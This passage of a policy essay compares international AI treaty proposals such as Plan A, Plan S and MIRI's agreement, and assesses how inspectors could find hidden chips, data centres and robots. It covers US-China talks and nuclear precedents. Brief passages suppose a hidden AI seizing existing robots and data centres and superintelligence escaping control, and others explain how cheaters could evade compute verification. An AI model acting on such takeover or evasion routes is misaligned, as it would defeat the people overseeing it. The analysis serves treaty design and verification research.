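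Plan A's supporters could reply that the zones solve much of this. If AI-run industry may operate only inside them, inspectors could count industrial machines there and ignore vacuum cleaners elsewhere. But someone would still have to decide which machines had to stay inside, and inspectors can't settle a dispute over what counts as a robot by checking that a machine is where its owner declared it. Friedman, in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, lists "classification rules" among the many things that rival governments would have to trust even under a supposedly trustless system.

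The reviewer at Bayesian Investor would leave robots out of the first agreement. The danger that robots could rebuild chip factories starts small and grows with their number, so governments could wait a year or two before capping them. Arguing about shares and definitions straight away might delay the urgent controls on AI training. The reviewer also worries that the cap would turn the deal into a partisan issue in the United States, with Democrats wanting a low cap to protect jobs and Republicans a high one to create wealth.

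This argument is good if the cap is meant to keep the deal reversible, but less convincing if it is meant to protect jobs. The reviewer's median forecast for a large shock to employment is 2031, a year before Plan A's cap on robots begins, and the reviewer expects Americans to demand some limit before then. The Chinese government would probably face less pressure, which could make a joint limit harder to agree on later. The reviewer is unsure whether an international cap on robots is worth pursuing.

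Waiting would also mean negotiating over chips and robots separately, when one could be traded for the other. China might accept fewer robots in exchange for more chips. If the first deal gave China the chips, the United States would have less to offer when the talks about robots began, and China might have many more robots to give up.

### A faster race if the deal fails

Davidson mainly objects to the amount of compute that Plan A allows. The plan holds back an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly design better AI systems, while companies keep building the data centres that would power one. Davidson compares this to keeping a fire outside a city while filling the streets with dry wood.

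The calculation uses the authors' own estimates. The world's compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040, and each tenfold increase makes an intelligence explosion about five times as fast:

- By 2033 it would be 5 × 5 = 25 times as fast, so a process that would have taken a year would take two weeks.
- By 2040 it would be 5 × 5 × 5 × 5 = 625 times as fast, and the same process would take about 14 hours.

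At that rate, a single year of fourfold growth would shorten a year-long explosion to about four and a half months.

Algorithms would build up along with chips. Developers would publish new ones and the Consortium would ban those that were dangerous, so anyone who broke the deal could start using all the banned methods at once. More companies and countries would also have enough compute to try. Davidson fears this would make the deal unstable. If a rival could reach superintelligence within a week, a government that suspected cheating would be tempted to cheat first.

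A commenter on Davidson's essay objects that compute is not the only limit on progress. More chips won't make a week-long experiment finish sooner, for example. This is a good reason to doubt Davidson's estimate that a year of progress would take 14 hours in 2040. But even if the true speed-up were a tenth as large, it would still take only six days.

The reviewer at Bayesian Investor replies that the danger depends on both the speed of the explosion and how much people know about controlling AI when it starts, and that they would learn more in each year the deal lasted. Which effect is larger depends on the risk without a deal. Davidson accepts that if an unrestrained race is 99% likely to kill everyone, making it faster hardly matters. If the risk is 10%, and a shortage of compute would have prevented an intelligence explosion anyway, Plan A could make things much worse by removing the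 shortage.

The paper acknowledges this problem and proposes the mutual destruction of new data centres as the answer. Robots make that less credible because, as Davidson points out, the two sides would also have to destroy the factories and robots in the zones, which by then would be most of the physical economy. A government might well prefer racing to losing that much.

Davidson leans towards starting the other way round, by banning new compute and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. Governments could allow more chips later if that turned out to be safer, but it would be very hard to make them destroy data centres and factories that had become valuable. However, better software can leak to secret projects, and the resulting models may be harder to understand. Limits on robots could probably be much looser than under Plan A, or absent at first, because inspectors could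 concentrate on stopping new chip factories.

### Plan S

The scenario also describes Plan S, short for "shut it all down". A new American president proposes a worldwide moratorium on developing better AI, and China agrees. Governments track most existing chips and check that nobody is using them for large training runs. They also ban research into better algorithms, some of which MIRI's agreement would ban too. People can keep using existing models, and the compute available for running them roughly doubles because data centres no longer use compute for training.

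Life would still change a good deal under Plan S. Kokotajlo thinks that even if AI stopped improving today, the next 20 years would bring as much change as the internet did, because companies have hardly begun to explore what existing models can do. But robots would improve much more slowly and would still need people to build and repair them. There would be less reason to cap their numbers, and permit fees would not raise trillions of dollars to share out.

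The paper proposing Plan A is sympathetic to Plan S and says it might be the better plan, because it is simpler and officials who don't understand AI well would have fewer chances to get it wrong. The paper still favors Plan A because it expects the shutdown under Plan S to collapse within about a decade. By then, researchers would have learned less about making AI safe than under Plan A, since they would have had only weaker models to study. Voters would also have more reason to defend Plan A, which would pay them $45,000 a year, than Plan S, under which they would give up growth and get only safety in return.

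The scenario may also underestimate what a shutdown would take. In it, AI research becomes as taboo as human cloning, and progress slows at least tenfold. The reviewer at Bayesian Investor thinks such a slowdown would require massive and intrusive surveillance, because it would be much harder to draw a line between permitted and forbidden research for computers than for cloning.

Plan S might not end the build-up of compute either. In the version Kokotajlo describes, companies can keep building data centres to serve existing models. If the moratorium then failed, developers could use those chips for training. Preventing this would require a production cap like the one MIRI's agreement allows for.

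Nate Soares of MIRI favours a shutdown but does not think trying Plan A first would be fatal. According to thezvi, Soares expects people who rely on AI to solve the problem of controlling AI to reach wrong answers. Plan A might, however, produce enough evidence of danger to persuade governments to switch to Plan S. They would have to switch early, because by 2035 they would be asking citizens to give up further increases in a dividend of $1 million a year, and the world would already have hundreds of times as much compute as when the deal began.

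## Could hidden chips and uncounted robots be found?

MIRI's treaty, Plan A and Plan S all require governments to know where the world's AI chips are. Koopmanschap and Barten divide this into three tasks: preventing the owners of monitored chips from misusing them, bringing every new chip under monitoring, and finding undeclared chips. They expect the search for undeclared chips to fail first as treaties set lower limits on training. Inspectors can watch a declared server by camera and follow a new chip out of TSMC's factory, but when they look for a secret data centre, they don't know whether one exists. Yet the eight proposals they compared focus most on misuse of chips already under monitoring.

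### Declared chips and new chips

Inspectors who cannot tell what a declared data centre is computing can cut its power as a crude last resort. If a treaty has moved the chips into a few monitored buildings, cutting power to one building can stop thousands of them. Lowering the limit on training makes monitoring more expensive because more sites need inspectors, but it doesn't make each site harder to watch.

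As a similar last resort, governments could stop production of new chips wherever they could not monitor it, because so few factories can make them. A lower limit would make it easier to steal enough chips to break it while they are on the way to a data centre. Eventually a small secret factory might also be able to make enough chips, but Koopmanschap and Barten expect such a factory to be larger and easier to find than the data centre using them.

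Inspectors would also have to track the right parts. High-bandwidth memory is convenient to count because only three firms make it. But some AI chips keep their data in SRAM, which is memory built into the processor, and *The case for more fine grained tracking of compute for AI* points out that tracking high-bandwidth memory reveals very little about these chips. A treaty could cover them by tracking advanced processors too, which is feasible because TSMC makes almost all of those.

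If new chips were tracked successfully, the search for hidden ones would have to succeed only once, at the start of the agreement. After that, the hidden stock could not grow and would shrink as chips wore out. However, Koopmanschap and Barten consider only what is technically possible. They don't examine legal and commercial obstacles or how the United States and China would check each other's enforcement.

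### What a hidden data centre gives away

A data centre turns nearly all its electricity into heat, so its cooling equipment is the best sign of it visible from above. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents can house its chips in a building of about 2,000 square metres, but it has to remove about 10 megawatts of heat, which usually takes cooling towers or large water-cooled chillers. In the United States, only 3% of commercial buildings of up to 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 43% of larger ones, so a row of towers beside such a small building would be unusual.

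The clue disappears at smaller sites. The table combines Koopmanschap and Barten's findings with the time H100s running at 40% of their peak speed would need to reach 10^24 FLOP, the limit in MIRI's treaty.

| H100-equivalents | Power | Cooling visible from outside | Other sites with similar power use | Time to 10^24 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | Large arrays of cooling towers | The biggest data centres, cryptocurrency mines and factories | 7 hours |
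| 10,000 | 10 MW | Cooling towers or water-cooled chillers, unusual for the building's size | Hundreds of data centres or more, plus smelters and paper mills | 3 days |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those at hospitals and hotels | Thousands of data centres, plus hospitals and cold stores | 29 days |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | Ordinary air conditioning on a 12-metre container | Millions of businesses in the United States alone | 10 months |

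The evidence on satellites comes mainly from a program that Joshua Clymer built to recognise data centres in images. In its test, the program found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size, which had capacities of 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts.

Four sites are too few to show that small data centres are invisible. A program that could find 30% of them would still miss all four about a quarter of the time:

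0.7^4 ≈ 0.24

The test also had no site between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so the true limit could be well below 10. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that their figure rests on this single analysis and that intelligence agencies may do better. But a government hiding a data centre would disguise it, so the perfect score above 10 megawatts probably overstates how reliably hidden sites would be found.

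Electricity records could also help reveal hidden AI data centres, which draw a steady load day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less at night. But smelters, chip factories and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. American officials have identified 137 cryptocurrency mining sites, some as large as 500 megawatts. An investigator would therefore have to visit many unrelated sites or compare the records with satellite images. The local power company would also have to cooperate, and an owner could avoid its records by generating electricity on site.

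People and paperwork may reveal chips and robots that instruments miss. Builders apply for permits, suppliers keep sales records, and employees sometimes talk. A site with 100,000 chips is easier to find this way than a container with 100, which may need very few suppliers and workers. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which relies on public sources alone, covers more than 500 systems and estimates that they make up only 10 to 20% of the world's AI computing power. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* recommends using satellite images alongside other methods, since permits and company publications are not reliable enough by themselves.

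An owner could also put the data centre underground. Sensors that pick up vibrations from fans and compressors might reveal it, but someone would have to place them nearby, so they are better for confirming a suspicion than for searching a country. Internet traffic would reveal little, because the heavy traffic of a training run stays inside the building. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that nobody could rule out a hidden site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though a site at the upper end of that range would be difficult to hide.

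For MIRI's treaty, this is a serious problem. A cluster of 10,000 H100s at 40% efficiency does:

10,000 × 989 trillion × 0.4 ≈ 4 × 10^18 FLOP per second

A cluster of 10,000 H100s could break the treaty's absolute ban by reaching 10^24 FLOP in about three days, in a building that satellites might overlook. The same cluster would need about eight years to reach 10^27 FLOP, the limit in *A Narrow Path* and *Keep the Future Human*, and even 100,000 H100s would need almost ten months. Governments could therefore rely largely on satellites to enforce the higher limit, at least while algorithms stayed the same. To enforce the lower one, they would depend on informants and sales records, which might not reveal every violation.

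### Checking use without learning secrets

Once inspectors have found a data centre, they must check what its chips are doing, which could expose a company's trade secrets or an army's military secrets. *Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025), a report from Oxford University, calls this the tradeoff between transparency and security. It concludes that governments could not verify rules on data-centre computing today, but probably could after about five years of serious effort.

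This conclusion is stronger than it may seem because Harack and colleagues made deliberately pessimistic assumptions. They supposed that developers could spread training over many small data centres with little loss, that algorithms might improve rapidly, that armies and intelligence agencies would use AI for secret work, and that a treaty might cover even that work. But they examined whether inspectors could check known computers, so their result doesn't help with data centres that nobody has found.

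Inspectors could use several independent methods, so that a cheater would have to defeat all of them. These methods would include signed reports from the chips, separate devices attached to the servers, interviews, and protected whistleblowers. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, a survey by Scher and Thiergart lists up to a hundred possible policies.

The simplest physical check is a limit on network speed, which would slow training much more than running finished models. A group of servers running a large language model typically sends and receives only a few megabytes per second, because prompts and answers are short. In training, a full update to a model with a trillion one-byte parameters is a terabyte, and sending it at 10 megabytes per second takes:

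10^12 ÷ 10^7 = 100,000 seconds, or 28 hours

A cheater could compress the updates and send them less often. The developers of a 72-billion-parameter model compressed theirs 146-fold and sent them every 30 steps. If the same method worked for a trillion-parameter model and each step took ten seconds, the servers would compute for five minutes and then spend about 46 minutes sending the result. Training would take roughly ten times as long, which would hinder a cheater but not prevent the training. Nobody has published results for this kind of training at the scale of the leading models.

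Another method is to repeat a sample of the work:

1. A device on the network cable records what goes into and out of a group of servers.
2. The operator gives inspectors a digital fingerprint of each record, so that nobody can alter the record later.
3. Inspectors choose a few records at random.
4. A small separate cluster runs the declared model on the recorded inputs.
5. If the outputs don't match, the inspectors investigate.

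The separate cluster can be small because cheaters don't know which records the inspectors will choose. A cluster with 1% of the site's computing power that works a tenth as efficiently could check one job in 1,000. Someone who slipped in 1,000 false jobs would then have a 63% chance of being caught, rising to 95% with 3,000 false jobs. Each job would also need a size limit, so that one false job couldn't contain a whole training run.

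Rival governments would argue over who supplied this separate cluster. If the inspectors' side built it, they could read the code it ran, but it might leak the operator's secrets. A strict limit on outgoing data would protect the model. At 1,000 bits per second, a trillion-parameter model with one byte per parameter would take about 250 years to leak, but a page describing a new algorithm would take less than half a minute. If the operator's side built the cluster, its secrets would be safe, but the inspectors would have to judge the work from outside, for example by the size of each input and the amount of computing it took.

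Harack and colleagues propose a neutral data centre, examined and trusted by both sides, that would run the checks and release only the result. *A system overview for near term low trust AI compute verification* describes another design, which can work with existing hardware and never lets confidential data leave the monitored site, even in encrypted form. For some checks, inspectors may not need to see the data at all. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) examines whether the electric current a chip draws matches a reference for the work its owner has declared.

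Checking that servers run only approved models is easier than checking that a training run obeys a limit. Lui (2026), in *Why we shouldn't go all-in for inference-only verification*, warns researchers against putting most of their effort into the easier problem. Where that effort goes affects which treaty is possible. A complete pause on training needs only proof that nobody is training, whereas Plan A lets training resume in 2030 and so needs proof of how developers train.

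Little of this is ready. When the company Amodo Design ran an early test of a method for provably wiping one rack's memory, the wipe took about a day and apparently still missed more than 100 terabytes. David (in Somerville) (2026) says in *Recent work on AI workload verification & how it differs from Plan A* that a treaty pausing training now would probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. Better tools would let the data centres switch back on. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, recommends building a fully verifiable data centre and wants intelligence agencies to develop ways to monitor other countries' computing without those countries' cooperation.

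Companies could start with audited records. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each AI company log how many chip-hours it spends on research, on customers and on other work, and publish the totals. They argue that simple logging would be too easy to cheat but that stronger audits could limit the error to about 6%. That margin seems small enough to tell whether a company has cut its research from two-thirds of its computing power to a fifth. But it would make the audits useless for enforcing a ban, because a company with a million H100s could misreport 60,000 of them, enough to reach 10^24 FLOP in about 12 hours.

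### Can inspectors find 98.5% of the chips?

Plan A's supporters are more optimistic about hidden chips. Astral Codex Ten says inspectors would find most chips easily, because they are in enormous data centres, and would trace the rest through the customer records of companies such as Nvidia and TSMC. The AI Futures Project expects these methods to account for 98.5% of existing chips.

Koopmanschap and Barten think that about a million of the 20.2 million chips in Epoch AI's count might remain unaccounted for after more thorough tracing. That is about 5%, over three times the share that Plan A allows for. Their figure is rough and based on public information, however, and governments that had signed a treaty could demand records that researchers never see.

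Hidden chips would be hardest to find in China. By Epoch AI's median estimate, smugglers had brought in roughly a third of the country's computing power by the end of 2025. Even if inspectors found every chip that China had made or legally imported, they would need to find about 96% of the smuggled ones to reach 98.5% overall. Customer records would help little with smuggled chips, because they end at a front company in another country.

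The Chinese government could probably find most of these chips itself. Their owners haven't necessarily broken Chinese law, and many would come forward if the alternative were losing their chips. The danger is that the government might then keep some of the chips secret, which paperwork from Nvidia wouldn't prevent.

In Plan A, the deal comes in 2029, when the world has about 200 million H100-equivalents. Chips smuggled before 2026 would make up only about 0.3% of that total, and many would have worn out. The 98.5% figure therefore depends mostly on how well governments track chips between now and the deal. It seems achievable if they start tracking them soon, but looks optimistic if smuggling grows as fast as the industry.

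The remaining 1.5% of 200 million H100-equivalents would still be 3 million chips. The scenario gives its secret project about 500,000, which at 40% efficiency would reach 10^24 FLOP in less than an hour and a half and 10^27 in about two months. The AI Futures Project is less worried than this suggests because the companies in the scenario would have about 200 times as much computing power for AI research as the secret project. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project estimates the cheaters would need more than a decade to set off an intelligence explosion.

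Plan A can therefore tolerate hidden clusters that would wreck MIRI's treaty, because it is meant to keep cheaters behind, whereas MIRI's treaty is meant to keep everyone below a fixed limit. But the decade is a forecast about AI research, which is much less certain than a count of chips, and a few better algorithms could shorten it. Astral Codex Ten accepts that once someone can train a dangerous model on a university laboratory's hardware, any deal between rivals would have to depend on trust, since anyone might be hiding a few scattered supercomputers.

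Some critics of Plan A add that its robots would make a secret project more dangerous. In a world with few robots and data centres, a hidden AI would have to build any army or large industry itself, and spies or satellites would probably notice. In Plan A's world of the late 2030s, it could try to take over the many robots and data centres that already existed.

### Counting robots

Hidden robots are harder to find than hidden chips in most respects. A data centre has to run for days or weeks to train a model, giving off heat the whole time, but a robot can stand in a warehouse with its battery disconnected until someone needs it. If each humanoid takes up half a square metre, 100,000 of them would fit into 50,000 square metres, the size of one large distribution warehouse, and the building would look like any other warehouse from above.

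Robots' behaviour is even harder to check. Harack and colleagues rate rules on AI-enabled weapons as very hard to verify today and still hard after five years of serious effort, the worst result for any kind of agreement they examined. They blame technical limits and political sensitivity, especially for detailed rules on how mobile devices behave. An army is unlikely to let a rival's inspectors read its weapons' software, because the inspectors might learn how to defeat the weapons. Even if it agreed, it could install different software after the inspectors left. Inspectors can leave monitoring equipment in a data centre, but this is harder with robots because they move around.

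This finding is about detailed rules in sensitive fields such as weapons, so it doesn't rule out verifying a limit on how many humanoids a factory makes. Inspectors could count the robots at the factory gate, which would reveal no military software. The 1987 treaty that banned American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles set a precedent by letting each side post inspectors at the gate of one of the other's missile plants. Harack and colleagues cite that treaty as a deal that better verification helped to make possible.

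Inspectors could also compare a robot factory's output with the parts it bought. Suppose a company declares 10,000 humanoids of a design that needs six planetary reducers, the gears in Denain and Rivière's forecast. It should have bought about 60,000. If its suppliers' records show 90,000, the company must explain the other 30,000, which are enough for 5,000 more robots. It might have kept them as spares or sold them to a maker of other machines, so the gap would justify a closer look but wouldn't prove cheating.

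Robots would still be much harder to count than AI chips. Inspectors would have to watch a large and changing list of factories, including any that sold bodies, hands and computers separately. They would also need a treaty to define "robot" before they could start.

The three tasks that Koopmanschap and Barten set out for chips would have different results for robots. Inspectors could register a good share of new robots at the factory. Preventing misuse would be much harder, because a software update can change what a registered robot does. Inspectors would rarely find hidden robots.

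A production cap is much easier to verify if it is meant to limit industrial growth than if it is meant to prevent attacks. If governments want to prevent an attack by hijacked or secretly stockpiled machines, a few thousand missing robots could be too many, and no realistic count would be accurate enough. If they want to stop a country from secretly rebuilding its chip industry, as in the debate over Plan A, the cheater would need far more robots, and those robots would have to build and run factories. Satellite images could show the construction even if nobody had counted the robots.

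Powerful robots also contain chips. If a treaty already tracked advanced processors from the factory, inspectors could follow those sold to robot makers and check how many robots they went into. This would help most with robots that can run a general AI model on board, since simpler robots can use older chips that a treaty would probably not track.

### Surveillance and home computers

Astral Codex Ten's *AI Chip Regulation Is Not A Dystopian Surveillance State* argues that Plan A's rules for tracking every AI chip would apply to chip factories, their large customers and data centres, and hardly touch anyone else. It responds to the many critics who say such tracking would need a global surveillance state. It compares the rules to American controls on medicines such as Xanax, which require factories and pharmacies to register, keep records and admit inspectors, and which most people never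 notice. The essay's guess is that Plan A would make AI chips one of the most heavily regulated American industries, around the 95th percentile, but would raise prices by perhaps only a few per cent.

It also points out that the Trump administration adopted several similar rules in January 2026, with little protest, as conditions for selling H200s to China. Plan A would increase privacy in one respect, by barring AI companies from keeping records of consumers' conversations.

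The comparison with medicines works for the register but leaves out the most unusual part of Plan A. Chips in the plan's data centres would eventually carry software that let either the United States or China halt the chips' work, whereas no foreign government can shut down an American pharmacy. The plan would also ban companies from training new models for anyone to download. Astral Codex Ten accepts this as a real loss of freedom, although enforcing the ban would not require searching people's computers.

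Home computers could be left out because they are so bad at training large AI models. The essay puts the largest successful training run on scattered machines at about 0.1% of the size of a leading one, and even that run used AI chips. The AI Futures Project estimates that training one leading model would take linking 5 to 10% of all the world's phones and computers. A government might be able to recruit that many machines, but not in secret.

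This reply holds only while consumer hardware stays scarce enough. If production were on course to reach about twice its present level, the AI Futures Project would want governments to limit sales with tradable permits, require new designs that cannot train AI, or do both. Production would reach that level in the mid-2030s at current growth rates, and sooner in an AI-driven boom. Plan A runs until 2040 and predicts the largest boom in history, so by its own forecasts the exemption for ordinary computers would probably not last. If manufacturers changed their chips, as Astral Codex Ten expects, nobody would need a licence for a laptop, but every phone and computer would contain a restriction that its owner had not chosen.

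Better algorithms would weaken the exemption too. If the compute needed for a given ability fell by two-thirds each year, matching a model that once took 5 to 10% of the world's phones and computers would take about 0.6 to 1.1% of them two years later. This could be acceptable for a while under Plan A if the leading models had moved further ahead, but not under a treaty with a fixed limit on ability.

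The objection about surveillance is stronger against low limits than against Plan A's register. A government looking for sites of 10,000 H100-equivalents could examine a manageable number of large buildings. To find sites of 100, it might have to search the electricity records of millions of businesses and encourage employees to report one another. MIRI's treaty would require registration of clusters of more than 16 H100s, so serious enforcement would need something close to the surveillance that critics fear, even if nobody inspected home computers.

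Registering household humanoid robots might be no more intrusive than registering cars, but checking what each one did would mean reading the records of a machine with cameras in people's kitchens and bedrooms. Governments that wanted to limit these robots without reading their records would have to count them at the factory and accept that they could not verify much of what happened afterwards.

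## Would governments agree and keep to the limits?

Inspectors can count chips and robots only where a government lets them in. The United States and China began discussing AI again in 2026, but their published documents so far are about exchanging information and keeping people in control. Neither has publicly offered to limit how many chips or robots it makes.

### What the United States and China have agreed

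The United States and China held their first formal talks on AI risk in Geneva in May 2024. According to Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, the United States sent technical experts, China sent political and foreign policy officials, and the discussion drifted towards politics and trade. *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026) reports that the Chinese side treated runaway AI as an academic worry and preferred to talk about export controls. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to keep AI out of the command of nuclear weapons. AI Safety in China's *China, US launch AI dialogue* describes a two-year freeze in talks on AI safety, which ended when Presidents Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start a new dialogue.

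The details came in September, when Xi visited Washington. *China and the United States Reach Eight Deliverables and Understandings* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists AI seventh of eight. The two sides would hold an "AI Dialogue" about risks and benefits, meet again in November, and open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The American wording, which *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes, is almost identical but calls the technology "super intelligence". China's list does not mention chips or robots.

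Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on November 19. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). Bessent first described the agreement as covering "any military decisions" and then as covering major operations. The difference matters because, if a general orders an attack and a drone then picks its own targets, a person has launched the operation but has not made every decision in it.

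The Chinese account is vaguer. In Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), Xi calls for the two countries to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control, but the article mentions no specific promise about military decisions. It would be hard to hold China to a commitment that only an American official has described.

Chips came up around the Shenzhen meeting, but as goods to sell. According to *Bahas Peluang Ekspor Cip ke Tiongkok* (Diniar, 2026), Trump told Fox News that companies like Nvidia should be able to sell what they make and that Washington might allow sales of Blackwell chips to China in two or three years. Neither Bessent's account nor Xinhua's mentions robots.

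Presidents Trump and Xi expect to meet again in Miami in December, and their trade truce runs until January 10, 2027 (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Nobody close to the talks seems to expect a treaty soon. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* predicts that one to two years of work will produce a collection of small measures, such as contacts between technical experts and steps to build confidence on cybersecurity and biological misuse. Before the September meeting, the consultant Paul Triolo thought the two sides might agree on a definition of "frontier AI model" (Washington Examiner, *US and China reportedly set to have artificial intelligence talks in September*). That is a modest goal, but a treaty would need such a definition to limit these models.

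### What the two rivals want

China's Action Plan on Global AI Governance, published in July 2025, supports risk assessments, safety standards and a central role for the United Nations. It also calls for more computing power, through faster construction of data centres and help for developing countries to build their own AI. The plan's proposed common standards for computing power would be useful to a treaty that counted chips. In October 2026 Foreign Minister Wang Yi said that China and the United States should discuss "globally applicable rules and standards", according to Xinhua's *China's top diplomat calls for China-U.S. joint efforts on AI development, governance* (2026). China therefore seems willing to accept international rules on AI, but a cap on chips would conflict with its published policy.

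A freeze would also keep China at roughly a tenth of the world's computing power. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, said that Chinese officials naturally see any American proposal for limits as "a trap". They have some reason to, since the United States has spent four years restricting China's access to chips.

American officials have the opposite worry. Bessent called the lead of American AI companies the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, so an equal limit would remove what the administration regards as protection. In Shenzhen, Trump also opposed global regulation that could control or stifle AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026). A future president might think differently, but would still need two-thirds of the Senate to approve a treaty. A president can make a weaker agreement alone, but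 the next president can abandon it. The United States left the 2015 Iran nuclear deal this way in 2018, while international inspectors were still reporting that Iran was complying.

Sebastian Mallaby of the Council on Foreign Relations suggests that Washington consider loosening its chip export controls in return for an AI safety pact with China, according to Domino Theory's *How chip export controls might factor into the U.S.-China AI safety dialogue*. The same article reports a worry that tighter controls could endanger safety talks by antagonising China. It also quotes Triolo, who warns that technical talks will be harder if the United States publicly portrays China's AI progress as dependent on loopholes and "illicit extraction".

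The bargain depends on China wanting what the United States can offer. Bessent said there had been few Chinese orders for the H200. In September, the chips that Washington had licensed were still not reaching China, according to *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* (Stan, 2026). Blackwell chips would be a more attractive offer, but Trump has already suggested selling them once Nvidia has something better, and China has no reason to give anything up for a concession it expects to get anyway. China probably wants chipmaking machines most. They would also be the riskiest thing to give, because China could keep using them for years after breaking the deal.

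There is some common ground. According to Tsinghua University, the leaders of AI companies in both countries have begun to speak more openly about preparing for AGI. If both governments came to believe that superintelligence could escape everyone's control, each would have a reason to stop that didn't depend on trusting the other. Neither government has yet said publicly that it believes this.

### Countries and companies with something to lose

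Four other places would have to cooperate because they host the chip supply chain, and each has a reason to hesitate. Many people in Taiwan believe that the world's dependence on TSMC makes other countries more likely to defend the island. A treaty that capped TSMC's output, or let American and Chinese officials run the inspections in its factories, might weaken that protection. Taiwan would also have to accept rules made partly by China, which claims the island as its territory.

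The Netherlands would be limiting ASML, one of Europe's most valuable companies, which earned more than a third of its revenue in China in 2024. The Dutch have already learned how quickly China can respond. In autumn 2025 their government took control of decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned maker of simple chips. China blocked exports from Nexperia's factory there, and within weeks carmakers on several continents warned of shortages. The Dutch government suspended its order in November.

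South Korea's Samsung and SK Hynix make high-bandwidth memory at home but also run large factories in China that the Chinese government could disrupt. Both kinds of limit would affect Japan, because its companies make chipmaking equipment as well as gears and screws for robots. These countries would have much less to fear if China signed the treaty; otherwise, they would bear much of the burden of a policy designed by the United States.

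Most companies would lobby against limits too. A quota might let Nvidia raise its prices, but MIRI's limits on chip research would hurt the company's business. Chinese humanoid makers have spent heavily on factories for a market that has hardly begun, so a tight cap could bankrupt many of them. American robot makers might welcome a cap that mainly held back their Chinese competitors, which would give China another reason to refuse it.

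### Chips for Peace

Countries without advanced chip factories, such as India, Brazil and Indonesia, have a different fear, which is that a treaty would keep them from ever catching up. In a 2024 essay, *Chips for Peace*, the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe proposed an arrangement meant to give such countries something in return. The name comes from Atoms for Peace, President Eisenhower's 1953 offer to share civilian nuclear technology. Members would make three commitments:

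1. Each regulates the development and use of advanced AI on its own territory to reduce risks to public safety and global security.
2. Members share the benefits of safe AI, especially with countries that would otherwise get little from it.
3. Members coordinate so that countries outside the group cannot undercut the first two commitments, for example by restricting their access to chips.

The United States and its allies could start an agreement without China, because they already control most of the chip supply chain. Joining could be a good deal for a country with few chips. Suppose Kenya wanted to run AI models for its hospitals. It would pass a law requiring safety tests for very large training runs, which no Kenyan company is likely to attempt soon, and in return it could buy chips or rent them cheaply.

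The main objection is that a few governments would then control everyone's computing power. Kenya, for example, would depend on them for the computing its hospitals and AI industry use, and they could change the terms later. The United States tightened its chip rules for Brazil, Malaysia and three other countries in November 2026, and no treaty prevented it. China could compete by offering chips or published models with fewer conditions, and its 2025 plan already appeals to the same countries.

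A written treaty could reduce the danger of abuse if it guaranteed supplies to members that followed the rules and let an independent panel decide whether they had. But suppliers would lose some of the control that makes the arrangement attractive to them. They would also have to worry about what happened to the chips. Canada gave India a research reactor in the 1950s, and the United States supplied heavy water for it, on the understanding that India would use them peacefully. In 1974, India used plutonium from that reactor in its first nuclear explosion. Renting out computing from a monitored data centre would be safer than handing over chips, but it would make the buyer even more dependent on the supplier.

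### Earlier attempts to limit dangerous technology

The most ambitious attempt never took effect. In 1946, when only the United States had nuclear weapons, its representative Bernard Baruch proposed that an international authority own or manage uranium mines and all dangerous nuclear work. Under his plan, no country could veto the punishment of violators, and the United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working. The Soviet Union wanted the bombs destroyed first and refused to give up its veto, and it tested its own bomb in 1949.

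A chip treaty would face the same dispute over who moves first, because the leading country would be asking its rival to admit inspectors. Plan A and the MIRI agreement have both sides declare their chips and accept inspections at about the same time, which handles this dispute better than Baruch's plan did. But they don't avoid the dispute over the veto. MIRI's text gives both founders a veto, so the coalition could not formally act against either.

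The Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, let five countries keep their nuclear weapons. In return for help with civilian nuclear power, the other members promised not to get any. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency check that nobody diverts nuclear material to weapons. In 1963, President Kennedy feared that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons by the 1970s, but only nine have them today. The treaty deserves only part of the credit, since American promises to defend allies such as Germany and Japan also removed much of their reason to build their own nuclear weapons.

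Limits can fail because inspectors miss a violation or because governments can't agree on how to respond to one. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme while inspectors visited the sites it had declared, and the world learned how large the programme was only after the 1991 Gulf War. Better inspections would have helped, and after the war the International Atomic Energy Agency sought wider powers to look for undeclared sites. In North Korea, inspectors noticed in 1992 that plutonium samples didn't match the government's declaration, but other governments could not agree on an effective response. After more than a decade of threats and negotiations, North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

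India never joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, objecting that it permanently divided the world into countries that may have nuclear weapons and the rest. India would have a similar complaint about a chip treaty run by the United States and China.

The Chemical Weapons Convention treats all its members alike, because none of them may keep chemical weapons. It has 193 members, and by 2023 they had destroyed all the chemical weapons they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes. Members may not sell certain chemicals to countries outside the convention, which gives those countries a commercial reason to join. But Syria, which joined in 2013 and declared about 1,300 tonnes for destruction, kept using chemical weapons, according to the convention's investigators. Any member can demand a short-notice inspection anywhere in another member's territory, but no member did so in the convention's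 first 25 years.

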